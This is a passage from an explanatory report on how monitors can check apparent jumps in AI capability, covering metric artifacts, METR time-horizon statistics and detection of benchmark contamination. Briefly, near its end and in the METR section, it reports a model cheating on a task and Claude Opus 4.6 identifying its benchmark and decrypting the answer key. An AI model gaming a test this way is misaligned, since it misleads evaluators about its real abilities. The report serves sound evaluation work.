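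Two other studies are weaker evidence, because their measures are partly all-or-nothing. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that models went abruptly from failure to high accuracy on some types of puzzle during training, but it scored answers by exact match. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare letter by letter. They found a transition in its vocabulary that didn't appear in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the metric may have made the change look more abrupt.

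The largest models in this line of research learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by surges in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model. This measure was also all-or-nothing, because it counted only the share of training problems that each model solved completely.

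Using an all-or-nothing rule as the training reward can make the learning itself sudden, not only the measured scores. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of training on tasks of increasing length, with a reward only for the right final answer. At first, rewards on long tasks come mostly from lucky guesses, from which the AI model learns nothing useful. Once it sometimes succeeds by correct reasoning, the rewards become informative and it masters that length quickly.

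These studies show that abrupt gains can occur without an all-or-nothing metric, but not how often this happens in frontier models. Most of the single-run models have fewer than 50 million parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that nobody has shown that numerical findings from the best-studied toy experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining.

### Attempts to predict a jump

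Performance on most tests is hard to forecast even when it doesn't jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Well-chosen metrics help, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later research that they don't remove all the irregularity.

One approach builds on PassUntil, the repeated-sampling method with which Hu and colleagues measured very low success rates. If a model's success rate *P* follows the usual scaling law, then

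$$\log(-\log P) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are constants. Plotted this way, the results for small models lie on a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to larger ones. This worked for HumanEval. But on five of eight tasks in which models had to learn unusual patterns from examples in the prompt, the line bent and improvement sped up with size. A forecaster who extended the early part of the line would have predicted too little.

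The need to get several steps right can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the scaling law, the combined line bends the other way, because the slowest-improving step increasingly limits the result. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a faster-improving one eventually determines its performance. This explanation is consistent with the curves, but they fitted the curves after the fact, with only 20 questions per task, and didn't look for the mechanisms.

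Snell and colleagues forecast jumps by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. In other words, weaker models could do the task after fine-tuning, and more examples moved the starting point further. The forecast has three steps:

1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples.
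2. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" used only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model to predict where 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would start to succeed on four tests. The forecasts extended to 4.3 times the training computation of those checkpoints for MMLU and 3.9 times for GSM8K, but only 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA and 2.3 times for CoLA, a grammar test. These forecasts were retrospective, since the larger models already existed. The paper also predicted that scores on APPS, a hard programming test, would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters. That prediction couldn't be checked, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and it solved only 0.16% of the problems.

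A third approach is to look inside the model for a component that an ability needs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings but different seeds to see when each would learn to continue repeated sequences. This ability depends on a component that tracks the previous token. When the component formed in each model almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability, with a median warning of about 15% of the training run. Howe registered the predictions before collecting the data, which is rare in this field.

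Howe's method can also raise false alarms. In an artificial language where tracking the previous token was useful in itself, the component still formed in all ten models that Howe had kept from acquiring the ability. A rule that also required other parts of the mechanism to be present gave no false alarms, but researchers can write such a rule only for an ability whose mechanism they already understand.

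### Three questions, different answers

These cases show how the answers can come apart. The last one is invented.

| Case | Abrupt? | Predictable? | Matters in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on long answers rises from 0.1% to 74% while per-token accuracy improves steadily | Only in the score | Often, from graded scores | Yes, if users need the whole answer |
| MMLU scores begin to rise above chance | Yes, as a bend | Not from flat scores; sometimes from fine-tuning | Not yet: 27% on a four-option exam is little use |
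| A small model learns to continue repeated sequences | Yes | Yes, from its components | Not by itself |
| Success on unusual patterns speeds up with model size | No | Not by extending the early trend | Not while success is very rare |
| A transcription tool's error rate falls steadily from 4% to 2%, the most a hospital will accept | No | Yes | Yes |

### When a jump survives rescoring

If a jump still appears after rescoring with a suitable continuous metric, a monitor can conclude that the all-or-nothing rule didn't create it. The jump could still be a false alarm, so the remaining checks are necessary. A new model that has memorised the test answers gives them a much higher probability than its predecessor did, and a continuous metric will show that jump too. A change in the prompt or in how well the model handles the answer format can have the same effect.

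A jump between two model sizes also doesn't show that the ability requires the larger size. The smaller model might have learned it in another training run, so a regulator who exempts all models below the larger size from testing could miss a dangerous one. The monitor should ask the developer for checkpoints from before and after the jump, and for results from any repeat runs. If neither exists, the monitor should report that the score rose between two models, not that the ability appeared suddenly.

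The monitor should also record whether anyone predicted the jump, because that affects how often to test. The best fine-tuning forecasts worked only for models trained with up to about four times as much computation as the current one. If a developer's next model will use ten times as much, a forecast from the current model probably won't give enough warning, so the developer should test checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model.

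## Checking the scale, the sample size and the ceiling

A jump that remains after rescoring can still come from the scale of the chart's axis, luck on a few tasks, or a test with almost no hard questions left. METR's time horizon is a good case for studying all three problems because METR publishes its data and several people have reanalysed them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of 30. The current suite has 228 tasks, none longer than about 30 hours.

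METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For 29% of the current tasks, METR has no usable times and uses an expert's estimate. Each model attempts every task about six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

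For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to these results. The chance *p* that the model completes a task of length *t* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still 4 hours, but the 80% horizon drops from an hour to 15 minutes.

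Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### The same progress on different scales

Suppose three successive models have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, all with β = 1. Whether progress appears to be speeding up depends on what goes on the vertical axis:

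| Vertical axis | Model A | Model B | Model C | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | Accelerating |
| Doublings since model A | 0 | 2 | 4 | Steady |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 80% | 94% | Slowing |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 50% | Accelerating |

All four rows are correct. Lewis argues that the data can't show which one tracks capability, because benchmark scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank models. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but AI capability has no such unit. METR's horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

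Lewis suspects that the exponential curve comes partly from how long people take to do hard tasks. Completion times multiply as a task gets harder for the person doing it, and they vary widely between people. In an experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems, though few people would call the maintainers 5 to 18 times as capable.

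The best reply, which Lewis considers, is that METR measured the human times independently of the models, so the models' success might have been unrelated to those times. For example, OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, didn't predict whether a model could do it, even though price ought to reflect the hours a job takes. Hours are also meaningful to an employer or a regulator without being converted into capability. I find this convincing for claims about task lengths and dates, since changing the scale doesn't change the month in which a model first completed half of the eight-hour tasks. But it doesn't justify the claim that one model is twice as capable as another.

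Drew Nguyen and Fithian checked how well human time tracks difficulty for AI. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose fairly evenly over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a slightly better model can move from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one. Six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, had horizons in that range, and some of their revised estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The strongest models' curves hardly changed. But there could be another flat stretch among longer tasks, in which case a small improvement would look like a large one.

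Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a separate scale that isn't measured in minutes. These abilities correlated almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), which is a good reason to count doublings rather than hours when judging whether a jump is unusual. This result doesn't fully answer Lewis, because the spacing of their ability scale also depends on an assumed logistic curve.

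### How many tasks carry the result

For an ordinary benchmark with *n* independent tasks and a score of *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a score of 75%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 6 percentage points on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and 3.8 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

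When two models have taken the same test, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their total scores. Suppose an old model scores 70% on 200 questions and a new one scores 76%. From the scores alone, the margin of error on the 6-point gain is about 8.7 points, so luck could explain it. But if the full results show that the new model solved 24 questions the old one missed, the old model solved 12 the new one missed, and both got the same result on the rest, the margin shrinks to 5.8 points. The gain is then just large enough to distinguish from chance.

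Repeated attempts add much less information than new tasks do. If attempts were independent, METR's standard curve would imply that all of a model's attempts at a task agree about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that they agreed 83% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example: on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If *m* attempts at each of *n* tasks have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

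$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With 19 tasks, 8 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.8, the 152 attempts are worth only about 23.

METR allows for this by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and refits the curve. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which has usually run from about half the estimate to double it. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times. It widened by 14% when ErnestScribbler included them.

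Only a small part of the suite determines a model's horizon, because tasks it always solves or always fails do little to locate the 50% point. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, counted just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most for that year's models.

In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this nearly five-hour difference came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine, but the horizon estimate still depended heavily on a few tasks.

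### Near the ceiling

When scores are near a test's maximum, a large improvement can look small. Going from 96% to 98% adds only 2 points but halves the number of failures. It also roughly doubles the odds of passing a task, as does going from 50% to 67%. If faulty grading makes 3% of the tasks impossible to pass, no model can reach 98% without cheating.

On METR's suite, the ceiling is the main reason the interval for Opus 4.6 stretches from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. It failed too rarely to show where its success rate drops below 50%. The 66-hour upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve into a region with no data.

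When little data constrains the curve, a better record can produce a shorter 50% horizon. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives failures on very easy tasks almost no probability, so a few of them make the fitted slope shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are no tasks above 30 hours to correct it. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

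Claude Mythos Preview went beyond what the suite could measure. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, but only five tasks were that long. A model that solves three of five tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR added the result in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A lower bound can't be used to calculate a growth rate, and a later model with a true horizon of 60 hours might look no better.

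The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but they take a lot of work. A comment under *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect. METR still turned to new, harder tasks for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

### Why the trend is steadier than any one horizon

An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every task is really 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2, and each is still double the last. This is why ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% even though individual horizons changed so much. Accounting for failed human attempts also raised the horizons, by 28% to 47%, without changing the trend much. Luck in the choice of tasks partly cancels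 out too, because an unusually easy set of four-hour tasks raises the horizon of every model that attempts it.

Errors that don't cancel also matter less over a long record. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. If o3's estimate alone were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error would be 1.2 doublings, about a tenth of the total. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are only 1.3 doublings apart, so the same error in one of them could account for almost the whole difference.

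The trend also has weaknesses. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look too short and the doubling time would be distorted, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened. Adding tasks can also change the doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time stable across reanalyses of the same tasks, but a different suite could give a different one.

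Lewis thinks the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be an artifact of combining two sets of tasks. Around then, models finished most of the single-step tasks and began to make progress on the longer ones. A model must get many steps right to complete a long task, so steady improvement would look faster once models reached the longer tasks, as with exact match on long answers. The data fit both this explanation and a real acceleration.

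Changing the definition of the horizon has a larger effect than any of these reanalyses. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it by the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Extrapolating the trend is riskier still. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of progress that matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Similar trends on other benchmarks offer limited reassurance because, as a critic writing in Transformer points out, many of those benchmarks also use guessed task times, and developers train their models hard for all of them.

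### Checking a reported jump

The time horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, which looked like a break in the trend. A monitor could have checked it in four steps.

1. **Compute the interval.** Opus 4.6's ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5's, on an earlier version of the suite, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), admitted to having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, so the monitor should also compare them task by task.
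2. **Count the tasks that carry the result.** This means listing the tasks on which the two models differ, removing the most influential group and recalculating. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 7.2 hours.
3. **Refit the data under another scale or curve.** Barry tried eleven alternatives, and reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours. Rankings tend to survive this step better than distances do. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, found that a different curve ranked the models in nearly the same way.
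4. **Compare the result with the trend.** At one doubling every 131 days, 4.9 hours would grow to about 7.3 hours in two and a half months. The headline estimate was 1.6 times that, but the estimate without the public tasks was almost exactly on the line.

The evidence therefore supported a real improvement but was not enough to show a break in the trend. None of these steps would detect a disputed scoring decision, such as whether to count a task as a success when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on it.

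Before claiming that progress has sped up, a monitor should wait for results from several more models, measured on a suite with enough tasks beyond their time horizons. A regulator who has to decide about safeguards sooner can use the number of tasks solved. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and that count doesn't depend on the choice of fitted curve.

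## Checking whether the model had seen the test

A gain too large to be luck can still have nothing to do with ability if the new model was trained on the test questions. This contamination is hard to avoid because companies train language models on text from across the web, where most benchmarks are posted.

### How test material reaches a model

The simplest way for a test to enter the training data is as a verbatim copy, when someone posts a benchmark's questions and answers online and a crawler collects the page. Training on reworded questions can also inflate scores. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level, and the usual filters missed those items. Translation hides a copy even better, since an Arabic version of an English question shares almost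 no words with it. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines translated test questions in Arabic corpora.

A model's training data can also contain the answers to a test without the test questions. People discuss competition problems on forums, and the fixes for the bugs used in SWE-bench are in the software projects' public histories. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical benchmark whose writers took their questions from published case reports. The model may have been trained on those reports even though nobody leaked the benchmark.

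Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). If one of those models had memorised a test, or someone asked it for problems like those in the test, the material can reach the new model in a form that no filter would recognise. Finally, a model with web access can look up the answers during the test.

Keeping a test private prevents leaks of its items, whether copied exactly or reworded, but not other kinds of leaks. Angulo and colleagues sort possible leaks into five types, and none of the 41 documents they audited addressed all five.

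Some of what a model gains from such material is legitimate. A student who works through past exam papers may memorise a few answers but also learns how to solve that kind of problem. An evaluator can distinguish memorisation from learning by checking how far the gain carries over to other questions. A model that has only memorised the answer "42" gets one question right. If it has learned the question's template, it can also answer the same question with different numbers, and if it has learned the method, it can solve new questions that require that method.

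The template case is the hardest to classify. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) proposes that scores on reasoning benchmarks have risen quickly partly because larger training sets contain more text that resembles the test items. If so, the models can solve those kinds of question, but their scores are weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

### How much memorised answers raise a score

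Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and solves the rest at a rate *q*. Its score *S* is

$$S = c + (1 - c)q \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{S - c}{1 - c}$$

If a model scores 80% and has memorised the answers to 30% of the items (*c*), its accuracy on the rest (*q*) is 0.50/0.70, or about 71%. Memorisation added only about 9 points, because the model would have solved most of the memorised items anyway. In general, memorisation adds *c*(1 − *q*), so a weaker model gains more from the same leak. A model that could solve 20% of the items without memorisation would gain 24 points.

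The formula assumes that the model gets every memorised item right, that memorising some items doesn't help with others, and that the memorised items are as hard as the rest. The assumption about difficulty matters most. Without the leak, the model's score would still be 80% if it could have solved all the memorised items by itself, but 50% if it could have solved none of them.

A developer who finds 30% of a test in its training data also can't set *c* to 30% in the formula, because models don't memorise everything they train on. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed the Hubble models, whose developers had planted benchmark items in the training data a known number of times. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. *The Contamination Paradox* describes earlier research in which leaked items had almost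 no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, as is common at the frontier.

Partial memories can matter too. Under a squared-error score such as the Brier score, a model that moves its forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome removes 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the error, so moving halfway removes 75% of it. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, but they deleted the outcomes of events from one copy's set. At the highest dose, 64 documents per question, the leaked outcomes helped about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

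### Searching the training data

Developers usually begin by searching for *n*-grams, which are sequences of *n* words, that occur in both a test item and a training document. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an item is suspect if shared 8-grams cover more than 80% of it. This search finds verbatim copies with little compute but misses lightly reworded ones. For example, a 20-word question contains 13 overlapping 8-grams, and replacing only the 8th and 16th words changes all of them.

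*IronLLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a compact language model checked for overlap with the test by both wording and meaning. They first looked for shared 5-grams, giving more weight to rare ones, and compared answers as well as questions. Then they searched the fine-tuning data for instructions similar in meaning to test questions, and counted a match only if it tested the same thing. Deciding whether it did takes judgement, and outsiders can't check whether the developers were too lenient, because they don't have the data.

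A canary string is a unique code that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files before training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-Bench in 2022. Outsiders can also use the string, by asking a model to complete it. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, but not necessarily on the test, because BIG-Bench's creators wanted discussions of the benchmark to carry the string too, and many later benchmarks built their own strings around it. A model that fails may still have trained on copies of the test that lack the string.

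### Looking for traces in the model

Without the training data, an evaluator can look for signs that the model was trained on the test. One sign is that the model assigns a higher probability to the whole benchmark file when the questions are in their published order than when they are shuffled. The published order is arbitrary, so if the model never trained on the file, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that this order gets a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles. Zhang and Stadie list these exchangeability tests among the established methods. The tests require access to the model's token probabilities, and they miss questions that appeared in the training data separately, in another order or in different words.

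Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, and membership inference relies on this. The method is unreliable for a single question, because models also give high probabilities to simple, predictable text they have never seen. Dataset inference therefore combines the weak signals from many questions and compares them with the signals from a reference set the model can't have trained on.

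Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three statistical methods for detecting contamination on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The methods were right in only 201 of 335 trials. Each method had 32 trials on text from the Pile, a public training corpus, and in half of them the models had trained on the text. Dataset inference was right in 28 of the 32. CoDeC, which checks whether showing the model another item from the same test lowers its confidence, reported contamination every time, so it was right in 16.

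Dataset inference did well there because the reference texts came from the same sources as the suspect ones. When the two sets differ in style or difficulty, the method can wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the suspect texts. Evaluators rarely have a well-matched set of unseen questions for a public benchmark, and those who do can simply test the model on it.

### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

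A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Questions published later can't be in the data, so if a model does worse on them than on earlier questions, it may have memorised the earlier ones. This method has worked on some older models. Zhang and Stadie used LiveCodeBench, which dates its programming problems by the contests they came from. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each dropped about 9 points relative to newer models at their own cutoffs, October 2023 and April 2024, with no significant drop at any other date tested.

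However, the comparison raises false alarms on questions about world events, because a model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff than about later months. Zhang and Stadie gave five flagship models forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. They also prove that more data can't solve this problem, because no one can tell from the scores alone whether a model memorised the answers or had recent knowledge.

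Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for an abrupt jump exactly at the cutoff, since knowledge goes stale gradually but memorised answers stop all at once, or subtracting the change in a comparable model that can't have seen the answers. With a version of the jump test, they found a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5. They compared it with archived forecasts that two earlier GPT-5 models had made before the events, and its advantage fell by 0.078 on the Brier scale at its December 2025 cutoff. Compared with models from other companies, the drop was only 0.034 and could have been chance. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs, though the test could have missed drops smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

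The lack of a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff doesn't prove that a test is clean. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the researchers made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers, scores fell by 0.7 to 5.3 points after the cutoff. Rewriting LiveCodeBench's problems without changing the solutions also removed its well-known drop.

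They then took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 31 of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 7 of the rewritten ones. Rewriting therefore makes the exposure harder to detect, but it probably also reduces how much the model gains from it, which makes the score more trustworthy.

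*InteractBench* (2026) offers only weak reassurance about frontier models. It divided its programming problems by year of release and found no sudden change in performance for six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A better use of the cutoff is to give both models a test that neither can have trained on. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad opened on 21 March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.8's cutoff. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that the model scored 96.7 and its predecessor scored 69.3. Leaked questions can't explain this rise, but the olympiad has only six problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

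### Freshly written twins and altered items

A twin test is a new set of questions written to match an existing benchmark. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is GSM1k, a twin of the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k's 1,205 problems without help from language models and kept the problems private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

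A twin test is useful only if it is as hard as the original, so the researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and discarded problems until the answers were about the same size. They then checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
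- Two models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both tests.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. By the formula above, a model that scored 80% on GSM8K and 72% on GSM1k would have memorised the equivalent of 29% of the original items (8/28). Overfitted models still had real ability. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but solved more than half of the new problems.

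The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop, so their scores were about right. That matters more for judging capability than whether they had trained on GSM8K, which they may still have done. If a model can solve 95% of such problems, memorising 30% of the test adds only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error for two tests of this size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable drop. The researchers thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone, so they suspected that strong models learn to solve the problems even if they have also seen the answers.

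A drop on a twin test can have causes other than leaked questions. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspected that its synthetic training data had passed on the reasoning without including the questions. Developers can also overfit a test without training on it, by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on it.

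Altering existing test questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and also concluded that language models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

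A reanalysis has weakened both conclusions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder even for a model that has never seen GSM8K. This difference accounted for half of the remaining cases. GSM1k avoided it by excluding problems with large answers. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

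Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to each question, which lowered scores by up to 65%. This suggests that the models were easily distracted, but the added sentence changes the task, so the drop can't show whether they had memorised the original questions.

Twins are much harder to write for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company instead had a Claude model compare each of the new model's fixes with the reference fix and estimate the probability that the new model had memorised it. Identical code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not.

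Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and compared the models on the rest. According to *Section 6* of the same summary, Mythos Preview kept its lead however strict the filter was, but Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve the contamination there. Mythos Preview's continued lead is good evidence against verbatim recall as the cause of the gain, but weaker evidence against subtler forms of recall, because a model could remember how to fix a bug and write the code differently. OpenAI ran its own probes and reported leakage on SWE-bench Verified.

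### Answers found during the test

None of these checks on training data covers a model that finds the answers online while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on six medical benchmarks, mostly with Tongyi DeepResearch, a model that searches the web in many steps. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the model came across the answers to nearly a quarter. When it found a leaked answer on MedQA, which uses American licensing exams, it had the right answer in 8% of cases just before and in 90% a turn later.

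The effect on the total score was much smaller, at most about 4%. Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. With *c* at 60% and *q* at 97%, the formula gives 98.8%, close to the observed 99%. A score can therefore be nearly accurate despite frequent leakage if the model could already answer the questions.

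Anthropic found even less score inflation on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company flagged 11 correct answers as leaked. When Anthropic blocked the leaks, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the same model also worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

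Turning off web access stops a model from finding leaked answers, but also from doing legitimate research. Without search, Tongyi DeepResearch's MedMCQA score fell from 87% to 72%, and the overall score doesn't show how much of that drop came from losing leaked answers. It is better to block pages that contain the test, as Anthropic does for Humanity's Last Exam, and to read the search logs, because no block list is complete. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, because that benchmark's questions come from the articles Valyu searches.

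### What an outsider can use

Someone without the training data can still use most of these methods, depending on what access the developer allows.

| Method | What it requires | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| *N*-gram search | Training data | None, unless the data is public |
| Canary string | Ability to prompt the model | A quick first check; only success is informative |
| Order test, membership inference | Token probabilities; for membership inference, also matched unseen items | Mostly for open models |
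| Cutoff comparison | Dated items, a reliable cutoff date and a control model | Good if the score falls abruptly at the cutoff |
| Twin test | New items of matched difficulty | The best direct estimate of how inflated a score is |
| Altered items | Templates or careful editing | A cheaper substitute, if the numbers and wording stay as hard |
| Search logs | Records of the queries and pages | Essential when the model had web access |

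Outsiders who have only published scores can also look for signs of contamination. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing benchmarks to see whether scores on one rose unusually after its release. Such a rise is worth investigating but doesn't prove contamination, since it could also mean that developers had begun training on that kind of task.

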